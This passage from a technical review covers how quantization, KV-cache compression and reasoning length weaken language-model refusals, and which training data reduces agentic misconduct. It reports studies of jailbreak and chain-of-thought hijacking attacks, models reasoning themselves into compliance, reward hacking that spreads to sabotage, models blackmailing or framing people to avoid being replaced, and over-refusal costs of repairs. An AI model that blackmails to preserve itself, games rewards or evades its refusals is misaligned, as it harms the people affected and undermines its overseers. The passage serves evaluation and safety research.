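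Wee and colleagues tested their objective with both weights and activations at four bits, which is harsher than rounding weights alone. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.6% on a multiple-choice safety test before quantization, 58.0% after quantization with the best competing objective, and 60.1% with theirs. The advantage was less than one point in three other models. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was slightly higher with their objective. The safety test was multiple-choice, so anyone using this method should measure refusals separately.

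### Compressing the KV cache

Weights can stay at full precision while the cache causes the same kind of problem. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested 11 models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They measured the share of refusals that turned into compliance when only the cache was quantized, a measure built like conditioned divergence:

| Model | Cache precision | Refusals lost | Lost after repair | Extra cache memory |
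|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 bits | 0.8% | 0.2% | About 3% |
| Mistral 7B | 4 bits | 15.2% | 7.3% | About 3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2 bits | 91.8% | 2.7% | About 3% |

Mistral is the most worrying case because its perplexity rose by only 3%, so monitoring would probably have missed the problem. Qwen's failure would have been obvious, since its perplexity was already 1,803 times the original at six bits. Much of the 90% therefore probably reflects a broken model rather than a specific loss of refusals. Gemma barely changed at three bits but collapsed at two, so a good result at one precision doesn't guarantee a good result at the next one down.

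Cache formats with the same number of bits can also affect refusals differently. In vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, Qwen lost 30.3% of its refusals with one eight-bit cache format and 7.1% with another. It lost 0.2% in a simulation with 256 evenly spaced levels. The format with the largest loss covers a very wide range of values but has only two bits left to distinguish nearby values.

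Xu and colleagues attribute the differences between models to the outlier problem from the rounding example. If the channels that carry information about refusal have small values and share a step size with an outlier, rounding can erase them. Giving each group of 64 channels its own step size helps in that case, as it did in Gemma. It barely helped in Qwen, where the fix was to keep the cache at 16 bits in the first two layers. The researchers' procedure for choosing a repair takes about 35 minutes on one GPU, but the repair itself can require much more memory. The small Phi-3.5-mini model needed 47% more cache memory.

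A companion paper, *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, attributes the differences to how developers trained each model after pretraining, rather than to its architecture. If so, a fine-tuned version of a model may need a different repair than the original does.

Adding as many as 8,192 tokens of filler didn't make the losses consistently worse. But operators compress the cache mainly to serve much longer inputs. A product with a 200,000-token window therefore needs a test near that length, using the same cache format as in deployment.

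### Formats and models that lose little

Four-bit quantization may rarely weaken refusals in well-trained models. Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, tested nine models at three precisions and six temperatures, collecting about 322,000 responses. Four-bit AWQ lowered the attack success rate or left it unchanged in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3 3B, the least safe model before quantization, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

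Temperature was a bigger source of unpredictability than quantization. At a temperature of 1, the rate of flipped decisions reached 53% in vulnerable models, even where average attack success changed only modestly. Quantization and high temperature together generally did no more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

Some formats also changed refusals less than others in these tests. By the judge model's labels, none of Kadadekar's GGUF builds at four bits or more changed refusals by more than 2.7 points, and Q4_K_M shifted neither of the models Kaya tested it on. But Kadadekar rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds, so that format isn't safe by default. No eight-bit weight build in Kaya's study shifted significantly after correction for multiple tests.

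Larger models may keep more of their refusals after quantization. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* analyzes more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints and reports that larger models lose less general quality, while small models trained on a lot of data lose the most. This result doesn't cover refusals. In the KV-cache study, the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small kept its refusals at four bits, while the 7-billion-parameter Mistral lost 15% of them. However, Qwen2.5 72B lost 98% of its refusals at two bits.

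Training at low precision from the start should avoid the problem, because the model learns to refuse in the format it will run in. OpenAI did part of this with its gpt-oss models by storing most of their weights in a four-bit format during post-training. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) places gpt-oss among the three safest open model families in its comparison. A model with four-bit weights can therefore have strong refusals, but without a 16-bit version trained the same way, we can't tell how the format affected them.

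Quantization-aware training usually means training a finished model further while simulating the rounding. Al Hakim and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this harmed safety more than rounding alone. Further training can weaken refusals even when the data is harmless, so the training data needs to include safety examples.

The evidence on refusals still comes mostly from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) describes tests of newer and larger models, including quantized versions of Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B, but those tests measured bias. I expect large current models to lose fewer refusals at four bits than the small ones did, but this extrapolation is too weak to justify skipping the test.

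### Testing each released build

Every build a developer releases needs its own comparison with the original. Testing only the smallest build isn't enough, because a larger build isn't always safer, as the 5-bit and 4.25-bit versions of Qwen2.5 3B show. The evaluator should record the exact weight file, the quantization software and its calibration data, the program that runs the model, and the format of the KV cache. Changing any of these can change the result even if the build's name stays the same.

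The original and quantized models should receive the same tokens, so that differences in chat template can't affect the comparison. The requests should include benign ones and cover every major language the product supports. Incoherent responses should have their own label. An eight-bit version is a useful third model to test, because it shows how many labels change when the rounding error is very small.

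Testing a four-bit build takes more requests than most comparisons because more of the labels change. In Kaya's test, about 18% of labels changed in two of the three models. At that rate, detecting a net shift of 5 percentage points with 80% probability takes about 560 matched pairs, compared with about 310 if 10% of labels change.

The main test should use the deployment temperature and sample each request several times. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen found that 18–28% of harmful prompts got both refusals and compliant answers across 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Quantization can also change how random a model's output is at a given temperature, as *TempQuant* (2026) describes, but the evaluator should still test the quantized model at the deployment temperature because that is what users will get.

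A developer with dozens of builds could use a quick screen to decide which to test first. Kadadekar's screen measures how much the opening words and length of refusals have changed. It flagged all nine builds in the table and one borderline case, and rated 23 of 45 builds as low risk. But Kadadekar designed the screen using those same builds, so builds with low scores should still be tested, only later.

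The developer of an open-weight model can make other people's builds easier to test by publishing the request identifiers, exact prompt format, sampling settings and the original model's result for each request. Anyone who makes a new build can then run the same requests and compare each result with the original model's.

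## Testing refusal with extended reasoning

Experiments support two opposite predictions about how extended reasoning affects refusals. One is that it helps, because the model has more chances to identify harm and recall its rules. The other is that it hurts, because the request and the decision are often thousands of tokens apart and the model can reason its way into complying.

### Deliberative alignment

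Deliberative alignment is a training method built on the first prediction. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) traces earlier safety failures partly to models having to answer instantly, and partly to their having to infer the rules from labeled examples. The method has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. It puts the relevant part of its written safety policy in the system prompt and has a model reason about a request and answer it. A judge model that can read the policy filters the results. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompt, but the reasoning still refers to it.
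3. It fine-tunes the model on these examples, which teach both the content of the policy and how to apply it.
4. It uses reinforcement learning, in which the same judge model scores the responses.

Reflection's recipe for Beam is similar, except that it rewrites the reasoning so that it no longer recites the policy.

OpenAI illustrates the result with a single chosen example, a harmful request written in a simple cipher. In its reasoning, the o1 model decodes the message, finds the rule that applies and refuses. *Jailbroken* used encoded requests as an example of mismatched generalization, and here reasoning fixes the mismatch by turning an unfamiliar input into a familiar one. OpenAI also reports that o1 had a better trade-off between resisting jailbreaks and answering benign requests than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. But o1 differs from those models in much more than its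 safety training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of deliberation.

### More reasoning in the same model

A month later, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, varied how much o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned. Most of their tasks had an unambiguous rule. For example, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text meant to change its answer. On these tasks, more reasoning usually drove the attacks' success rate toward zero, even though the researchers hadn't trained the models against the attacks.

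On harmful requests, more reasoning helped against a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks but made little difference against an automated attacker that rewrote its request after each failed attempt. The researchers suspect that many of the rewritten requests were for information that the policy allows, in which case the judge was counting acceptable answers as failures.

They also had 40 people attack o1-preview without knowing how much it was reasoning. At each of five levels, the testers worked until they had 20 successful prompts, which the researchers then tried at the other levels:

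| | Level 1 (lowest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest reasoning level doubled the number of attempts an attack needed to succeed, but didn't prevent it from succeeding. The number of attempts hardly differed among the middle three levels, so an evaluator who tested only those would have seen no effect.

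At every reasoning setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of runs with the most reasoning than in runs of median length. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to unproductive loops, but a confusing attack could also cause both the long reasoning and the failure. To measure the effect of reasoning length, an evaluator should therefore vary the setting rather than compare long and short runs within it.

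### Explicit and inferred harm

More reasoning seems to have little effect on whether models refuse openly harmful requests. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 open models with reasoning budgets of 100 to 16,000 tokens. They cut the reasoning off at the limit, or prompted the model to continue if it stopped early. Refusal rates stayed roughly flat as the budget grew, at about 70% for Qwen3-8B. With more reasoning, the same models got better at ignoring instructions planted in a document when the prompt told them to ignore such instructions. QwQ-32B's success rate on this task rose from about 35% to 75%.

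Switching reasoning on or off also had little effect on refusal in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026). It changed the refusal rates of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 by at most 1.5 percentage points.

Reasoning matters more when the model has to infer the harm. Fu and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of GPT-oss-120b in their test with harmful aims split into fragments. These are the shares of safe responses:

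| Effort | Fragments alone | Fragments in 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 72% | 12% |
| Medium | 91% | 40% |
| High | 92% | 63% |

High reasoning effort made the model five times as likely to respond safely to long inputs, but 37% of its responses to them were still unsafe. When the model was given the fragments alone, nearly all of the gain came from raising effort from low to medium.

The paper also gives averages across all three input lengths of 27.0%, 64.6% and 80.4%. The 27.0% average doesn't fit the table, because the rates of 72% and 12% at the other two lengths would bring it to 28% even if the model had never responded safely at 16,000 tokens. The direction of the effect is clear, but the figures for each length are better to quote.

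The reasoning of the smaller GPT-oss-20b suggests what the extra effort does. At 16,000 tokens, Fu and colleagues sorted its responses as follows:

| Effort | Average reasoning (characters) | Safe | Missed the harm | Warned but complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 1,949 | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 3,884 | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the model noticing harm it had missed at low effort. Unsafe responses that included a warning fell more slowly, so their share of all unsafe responses rose from 22% to 43%. Better recognition of harm wouldn't prevent these. The analysis is observational, and other effects of reasoning may also have contributed.

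### When the reasoning is about something else

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, studied the opposite case, in which a model reasons at length about something harmless before it deals with a harmful request. They found a refusal direction in Qwen3-14B, then kept the prompt fixed and varied the length of the harmless reasoning. As the reasoning got longer, the refusal signal for harmful requests weakened, most in the later layers, while the signal for harmless requests barely changed.

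The researchers also looked at attention heads, the components that determine how much each earlier token influences the current one. With longer reasoning, the heads gave the harmful part of the prompt less weight relative to the harmless part. Disabling the heads that showed this shift most clearly weakened the refusal signal more than disabling the same number of random heads. This is good evidence that the shift in attention contributes to the loss of refusal, at least in that model.

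In a smaller experiment, s1-32B complied with 27% of harmful requests when the researchers cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned normally and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason for longer. The last condition changed the prompt as well as the length, so length alone may not explain the rise from 51% to 80%. In GPT-5-mini, the effort setting had no consistent effect on the attack, which succeeded 72% of the time at minimal effort, 76% at low and 68% at high. Each setting was tested on 50 requests, so the largest gap is only four requests.

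Zhao and colleagues designed their prompts to defeat refusals, so their success rates don't predict failures in ordinary use. The mechanism could still matter there, because an agent that debugs software for an hour also produces a lot of harmless reasoning before reaching a step it should refuse.

### Reasoning training that weakens refusals

Training a model to reason can weaken its refusals, even if the training data is harmless. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) compared open models before and after other developers trained them to reason about subjects such as math and code. The share of 313 harmful requests that received harmful answers rose from under 5% before this training to 60–95% after it. The pattern held in models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and after both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These rates use a low threshold for harm (2 on a scale of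 1 to 5), whereas Fu and colleagues counted only a 5 as unsafe.

The models could still recognize the requests as harmful, labeling 95–99% of them unsafe when asked to classify them. But in their reasoning they often invented an innocent explanation, such as that the user was a security professional. These explanations appeared in roughly 20–60% of the harmful answers, so they account for only some of the failures to refuse.

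To test whether the arguments had an effect, Yong and Bach regenerated each sentence that excused the request until it no longer did. The original sentences lowered an internal measure of perceived harm and raised an internal measure of compliance, while the replacements had little effect on either.

A small amount of safety data prevented most of the damage. Yong and Bach retrained one model on its original 1,000 reasoning examples plus 50 examples of reasoning about safety policies. The model then refused over 95% of harmful requests without losing reasoning ability. About 37% of its safe responses still contained an argument for complying, which the model then rejected.

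Refusal rates on harmful requests don't reveal the cost of a repair. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, compared several on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1:

| Repair | Harmful answers | Benign requests refused | Math score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 5.2% | 75.2% |
| Start the reasoning with a fixed safety phrase | 10.5% | 22.4% | 67.4% |
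| SafePath (train the model to start that way) | 2.6% | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| STAR-1 (train on 1,000 safety-reasoning examples) | 0.3% | 25.2% | 76.6% |
| Insert one learned token before the reasoning | 2.2% | 11.6% | 75.2% |

The last row shows the researchers' own method, which leaves the rest of the model unchanged. It has the best balance in this table. However, it was much less resistant to jailbreaks than STAR-1, and the model's score on a harder math test fell from 40.0% to 26.7%.

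### Where the decision forms

Yamaguchi and colleagues studied where in the reasoning the decision to refuse forms. They generated five reasoning traces for each of 1,946 harmful and borderline requests, then sampled five answers from every trace. Answers from the same trace agreed much more than answers from different traces. In GPT-OSS-20B, the trace almost completely determined the outcome.

The researchers then picked requests whose outcome depended on the reasoning trace, and restarted the reasoning after each sentence to see when the outcome became fixed. In the R1-trained Llama model, the first sentence often fixed it. For one request about identity theft, an opening that began "someone is asking me" led to a refusal in all 15 continuations, while one that began "I'm trying to figure out" led to almost complete compliance. The same openings had broadly similar effects in a Qwen model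 that DeepSeek had also trained on R1's outputs.

In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment, the outcome became fixed more gradually. One explanation is that the Llama model learned to imitate the form of deliberation without learning to deliberate. The two models also differ in size, so the comparison can't establish this.

Two studies found that the internal signal is lost at different points. Yang and colleagues found that at the first generated token, the signal was lower in R1-trained models than in ordinary chat models from the same families. Forcing the reasoning to start with a single safety-related token cut harmful answers from 37% to 4% in the Llama model and from 49% to 20% in a Qwen model. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) studied the same two models but found that the signal stayed high through most of the reasoning, then fell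 sharply at the last few tokens. Better-aligned models showed little or no such drop.

The two teams measured different things. Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from normal answers to ordinary ones, so the classifier may partly detect a harmful topic rather than an intention to refuse. In that case, the model could have represented the request as harmful throughout, even while it was already moving toward complying.

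Methods from ordinary chat models therefore carry over only partly. Researchers usually look for a refusal signal in chat models at the end of the prompt, but a reading there can look fairly normal in a reasoning model that is about to comply. Erasing the refusal direction raised Qwen3-14B's compliance with harmful requests from 11% to 91% in Zhao and colleagues' test, but it worked less reliably in the four models that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested.

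### Which prediction is right

Whether the reasoning dealt with the safety question explains much of the disagreement. Extra reasoning helped when the model had to work out that fragments added up to something harmful, or apply a rule in its prompt. It did little for openly harmful requests, where there was less to work out. The refusal signal weakened when the reasoning was about something else.

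Yong and Bach's results are an exception, because their models did reason about safety. In over 85% of the cases where a model argued itself into complying, it had first noted that the request was harmful or illegal. Training therefore has to teach models to act on that conclusion as well as reach it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) supports this with its finding that extra computing improves robustness most when the model is already robust and the input resembles its training data.

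Some of the apparent improvement in reasoning may also be a general shift toward refusing. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that models often decide early in their reasoning whether to refuse, and that current defenses may mainly increase refusals rather than help models tell harmful requests from benign ones. The over-refusal rates in Yang and colleagues' comparison are consistent with that second finding.

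An early decision could also reconcile two results that seem to conflict, though nobody has tested this directly. Yin and colleagues got more refusals from poorly aligned models by cutting their reasoning short, while Wu and colleagues saw no change between reasoning budgets of 100 and 16,000 tokens. If some models make the decision to comply in the first sentence, even 100 tokens was long enough to include it.

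### Running the test

The evaluator should test every effort setting that users can choose, including no reasoning if the product allows it, because results at one setting don't predict results at another. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tested eight models on four benchmarks and found that higher effort usually raised overall success, but models sometimes failed tasks at higher effort that they solved at lower effort.

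The name of a setting is also a poor guide to how much a model reasons. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), Claude Opus 5 showed visible reasoning in none of 720 runs at low effort, none at medium and 24 at high. Those runs posed moral dilemmas rather than harmful requests, but a refusal test could also end up comparing three settings that all produce almost no reasoning. The label "off" can be misleading too. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), Qwen3-8B wrote an average of 4,062 tokens on competition math problems with reasoning off and 11,394 with it on. Evaluators should therefore log the number of reasoning tokens in every run. For agents, they should also log the number of steps, because agents often take more steps with reasoning off.

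Reasoning and answer need separate scores. When Wu and colleagues scored only the reasoning, safety fell by 20–40% as the budget grew, even though the final answers were no less safe. Longer reasoning has more places for harmful text to appear, just as a longer conversation has more replies that could be unsafe. The combinations call for different responses:

| Reasoning | Answer | What it suggests |
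|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mention the harm | Complies | The model may not recognize this kind of harm |
| Notes the harm | Complies | The model doesn't act on what it recognizes |
| Contains harmful details | Refuses | Safe only if users can't read the reasoning |
| Argues for complying, then rejects the argument | Refuses | A pass, but worth retesting under pressure |

If an agent calls tools while it reasons, the evaluator should score those calls as actions, even if the final answer is a refusal. If the provider hides the reasoning, an outside evaluator can score only the answer and the actions.

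The judge that scores the answer shouldn't see the reasoning, since a thoughtful discussion of ethics could make a harmful answer look better. Searching for stock phrases to detect refusals is also risky, because reasoning can change how a model words its refusals even if it refuses just as often. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, reasoning cut the share of Qwen3-32B's refusals that gave no explanation from 18.3% to 8.9%.

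Each repeat of a request should start with new reasoning. With $k$ traces per request and $m$ answers from each, the variance of the estimated refusal rate for that request is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{trace}}}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{km}$$

where the first term comes from differences between traces and the second from differences between answers to the same trace. If the trace fixes the outcome, the second term is close to zero, and 25 answers from five traces contain little more information than five answers. Runs that reach the token limit before giving an answer need their own label, because otherwise a low limit could look like a high refusal rate.

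The requests should include some that are openly harmful, some whose aim the model has to infer, and some long, ordinary jobs with one harmful step. A test with only the first kind would probably show little difference between settings. With 200 harmful and 200 benign requests of each kind, five settings and three traces per request, the test takes 18,000 runs. A team that can't do that many could start with the default setting and the lowest one. The lowest matters because users who want fast or cheap answers will choose it, and because it had the worst results in both Zaremba and colleagues' human test and Fu and colleagues' experiment.

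## Choosing training data that closes the gap

When a model stops refusing in its deployment configuration, a developer can train it in that configuration or look for cheap data whose effects carry over. This choice matters most for agents, because agent runs cost much more than chats. Cheap data doesn't always work; training on ten-shot prompts, for example, left the many-shot curve as steep as before. Most quantization repairs change the rounding rather than the training data.

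Most research on which training data to choose measures misconduct rather than refusal. In misconduct, the agent does harm that nobody requested in order to reach a goal, for example by blackmailing an engineer who plans to replace it. These studies are only indirect evidence about refusals, because a model could refuse every request for a phishing email and still falsify a log to finish its own task.

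### A repair that worked only in chat

The clearest failure of cheap data appears in Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025). The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, such as ending the program before the tests could fail, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating earned the reward. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to coding. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) lists sabotage of safety research and reasoning about harmful goals among the results.

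MacDiarmid and colleagues then applied ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts. The model behaved well on chat-like tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, so a team that tested it only in chat would have concluded that the training had worked. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites this result as evidence that later fine-tuning can fail to generalize beyond chat. More varied safety prompts worked better.

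Other researchers have had mixed success reproducing the original problem. The UK AI Security Institute partially reproduced it in open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). Most of the models learned to cheat, but their other misconduct was inconsistent. Averaged over all the tests, it reached about 15% in the worst run and stayed much lower in most others. When another team trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on a wider variety of coding tasks, both models learned to cheat but showed almost no misconduct elsewhere. Jose and Stastny, however, found broad misconduct in Llama 3.3 70B.

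None of these three experiments repeated the chat-only safety training, so the finding that it fails in agentic tasks rests on one company's work with a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. The reproduction does offer a hint of a similar gap between chat and agentic behavior. After one of its training runs, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model gave misaligned answers to 5.5% of questions about alignment, but in an agentic scenario where it could frame a colleague for breaking the law, it did so 65% of the time. The two tests differ in more than format, but a team that only asked this model questions would have had little idea how it would act.

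### What Anthropic changed after Claude 4

Kutasov and colleagues investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people in fictional scenarios. They considered whether the safety training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, or whether other training had caused it. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in what the harmlessness training covered, since nearly all of it was chat without tools.

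In their main experiments, they fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 and measured its average rate of misconduct across three scenarios that gave it chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The rate was 22% before the fine-tuning.

The researchers first tried training data that closely resembled the test. They had Claude write scenarios in which an assistant with a strong goal finds an unethical way to achieve it, then trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which the assistant never took the unethical option. Misconduct fell only to 15%.

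Next, the researchers changed how they generated the responses. They added instructions to the system prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to act openly within established rules, then removed these instructions before training. The assistant had already behaved well in the transcripts, but now it also explained its ethical reasoning. Training on the best version reduced misconduct to about 3%, and increasing the data to about 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

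The cheapest dataset, chats in which the assistant advises users on ethical dilemmas, looked much less like the test. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network automated defenses should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, explains why people with more knowledge of the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approvals. Three million tokens of such chats matched the result from 85 million tokens of test-like data. (The post's introduction gives the resulting rate as zero, while the comparisons in the body imply about 1%.)

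| Training data | Basic responses | Improved responses |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios like the test | 15% (30 million tokens) | 3% (about 30 million), 1% (about 85 million) |
| Chat advice on dilemmas | 19% (without the final rewrite) | About 1% (3 million) |

The table shows rates of misconduct. Improving the responses lowered the rate much more than making the scenarios resemble the test. In the last step of producing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the rate was 19%, barely below the original 22%. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

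The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers improved the two kinds of data in different ways. The figure of 3 million tokens also understates the compute required, since it counts only the final text. A model had to draft, review and rewrite the scenarios and answers. But this work still involved only short texts and didn't require running an environment.

The advice data also dealt with the same problem as the test, though it differed in format and in who faced the dilemma. The procedure for writing it started from a summary of the behavior that worried Anthropic, which was a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests. General advice about ethics may therefore not be enough to make refusals carry over to tool use.

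### Similar results at other companies

Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* applies these methods to Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers trained the model on single-turn advice chats, then ran four tests in different formats. Two involved tools. In the third, a simulated therapy client tried to get the model to endorse delusions, and in the fourth, an automated auditor pressed it for five turns to violate one of its principles. The chat training improved results on all four tests, with gains ranging from mild to significant. This suggests that well-written single-turn data can also help in longer conversations.

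Google DeepMind also found that training on the new data sometimes made the model worse at using tools, because the data contained no tool calls. The model may then give a false reason for not calling a tool, which can be mistaken for a principled refusal. Mixing the new data with the usual fine-tuning data helped, and worked better than adding the new data at the end.

Repeated patterns in data from cheap settings can cause other side effects. An early Gemini dataset contained many examples of the model asking for clarification when a question was vague. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even about "What is 1+1?" In response, the team had a model search batches of transcripts for recurring patterns before training.

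OpenAI obtained a similar result with reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a model's usual training data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. They compared this model with one trained on only the usual data, using the same amount of computing. The new model did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, with an average improvement of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. It improved significantly on 30 evaluations and declined significantly on three. One improvement was a reduction in deceptive tool use, although the new conversations hadn't specifically trained good behavior with tools.

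Jagadeesh and colleagues ran a control that many studies lack, training another model on the same conversations but rewarding general helpfulness instead of the traits. The model trained on the traits improved significantly on seven of ten representative evaluations, while the control improved significantly on none. The scenarios alone therefore weren't enough, much as Claude's advice data did little without good answers.

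They also trained a model only on conversations about health, and it improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On impossible coding tasks, where a model can pass only by cheating, its score for good behavior rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. These results are better evidence than Anthropic's that training can carry over to a different subject as well as a different format.

The evidence is weaker for refusals. The evaluations included AgentHarm, but both models already scored near the top on it. The average improvement of 9.1 points mostly reflects other behavior, such as honesty and medical advice.

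### Adding unused tools to the chats

Kutasov and colleagues also tried an easy change to existing safety data. They took chats in which users made harmful requests, left the requests as they were, and added tool definitions and more varied system prompts. The tools were never useful for the request, and the model never had to call one. During reinforcement learning, misconduct fell faster when the training data included some of these altered chats than when it included only the original chats.

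The post's introduction says that the change "substantially reduced" misconduct, while the body calls the improvement small but significant. The body's description is safer to quote because it accompanies the comparison itself. The experiment changed the system prompts along with the tools, so it can't establish how much the tool definitions contributed.

Even a small effect could be worth the extra tokens. Suppose the tool definitions add 1,000 tokens to a 500-token chat. The same token budget then covers a third as many chats, but that is still about nine times as many as the 13,400-token agent runs it could cover.

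Adding unused tools to the training chats may also affect refusals more than misconduct. Tool specifications alone seem to weaken refusals in several open models, and these chats would give a model examples of refusing when the specifications are present. Kutasov and colleagues trained on harmful requests from users but measured misconduct, so their experiment didn't test this. A developer could test it in a few days by training on each version of the chats and comparing how often the resulting models refuse when they have tools.

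### Explaining the principles before giving examples

Another approach adds a training stage, often called midtraining, between pretraining and the usual fine-tuning. In this stage, the model is trained on synthetic articles, stories and discussions about how it should behave and why. These documents contain no user requests or tool calls, so they resemble deployment even less than chats do. They are meant to influence what the model later learns from a limited set of examples, as in the experiment where two models generalized differently after training on the same cheese preferences.

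Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, applied this to misconduct. They wrote a specification that explained, among other things, why fear of being replaced can lead to bad judgment. They trained two Qwen models on documents about it and then on single-turn chats that followed it. In the test, the model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and has a chance to do harm to prevent this:

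| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| Chats with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then chats | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the chats came close to this result alone. Adding the documents meant that a given result took 10 to 60 times fewer chats, depending on the model and the kind of chat. But with up to 80,000 chats that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached almost zero misconduct with or without the documents, so they may be most useful to a team with few good examples. As with Claude's advice data, the training data matched the test in subject but not in format.

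Li and colleagues also compared ways of writing the specification. When it contained only rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful act in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the reasons for the rules reduced it to 2%.

Other experiments with such documents have gone less well. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained a model similar to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of stories and articles about AIs behaving well, then on reasoning tasks, with no safety training. On agentic tests, the model was indistinguishable from one trained without the documents and from one trained on documents about AIs behaving badly.

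The difference may come from the training that followed the documents. Li and colleagues followed theirs with chats that demonstrated the same principles, while OpenAI left out safety examples to isolate the effect of the documents. Kutasov and colleagues combined documents about Claude's constitution with fictional stories and reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through reinforcement learning, but the environments used were aimed at harmlessness. *Constitutional midtraining content presence drives alignment* reports that midtraining weakened a tendency to blackmail that later fine-tuning introduced, but most of the other gains it describes were temporary.

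Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied how easily later training can undo the effect. They had models choose ships for trading runs, either by following a charter of rules or by maximizing profit. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 example decisions in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives conflicted, this model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the examples (2%) to favor profit reduced this to 13%.

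The two versions of the model behaved differently, but in chat both accurately described the charter's clauses and endorsed them at about the same rate. If the result holds for real safety training, a small amount of conflicting data could stop a model from acting on a principle without changing its answers about that principle. Data that rewards an agent for finishing a task by any means might have this effect, though the experiment used a simple game and didn't test that.

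The documents also gave limited help with rules that the later examples left out. The charter had seven clauses, and the example decisions demonstrated only five. On the other two, training on the charter raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance from 19% to 53%, and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model's from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents described those two clauses without showing any model following them. A developer can't assume that a model will infer every necessary refusal from a written policy and examples that cover only part of it.

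Jose and Stastny found an even wider gap between stated beliefs and behavior. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating on tests as compatible with good conduct, hoping that it could then learn to cheat without becoming worse in other ways. The model came to describe cheating favorably, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it scored higher on misconduct (0.37–0.55) than models that had learned to cheat without the documents (0.25–0.36). A short instruction that cheating was acceptable, given while the model was cheating, prevented the wider misconduct.

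### Training refusals for use with tools

Fewer studies measure whether models refuse harmful users, and most of those use small models. The most direct test of cheap training data is *Before Retrieval Begins*, which trained seven open models on 80 written refusals and 80 benign answers, all without tools. It then measured how often each model opened a web page to carry out a harmful request.

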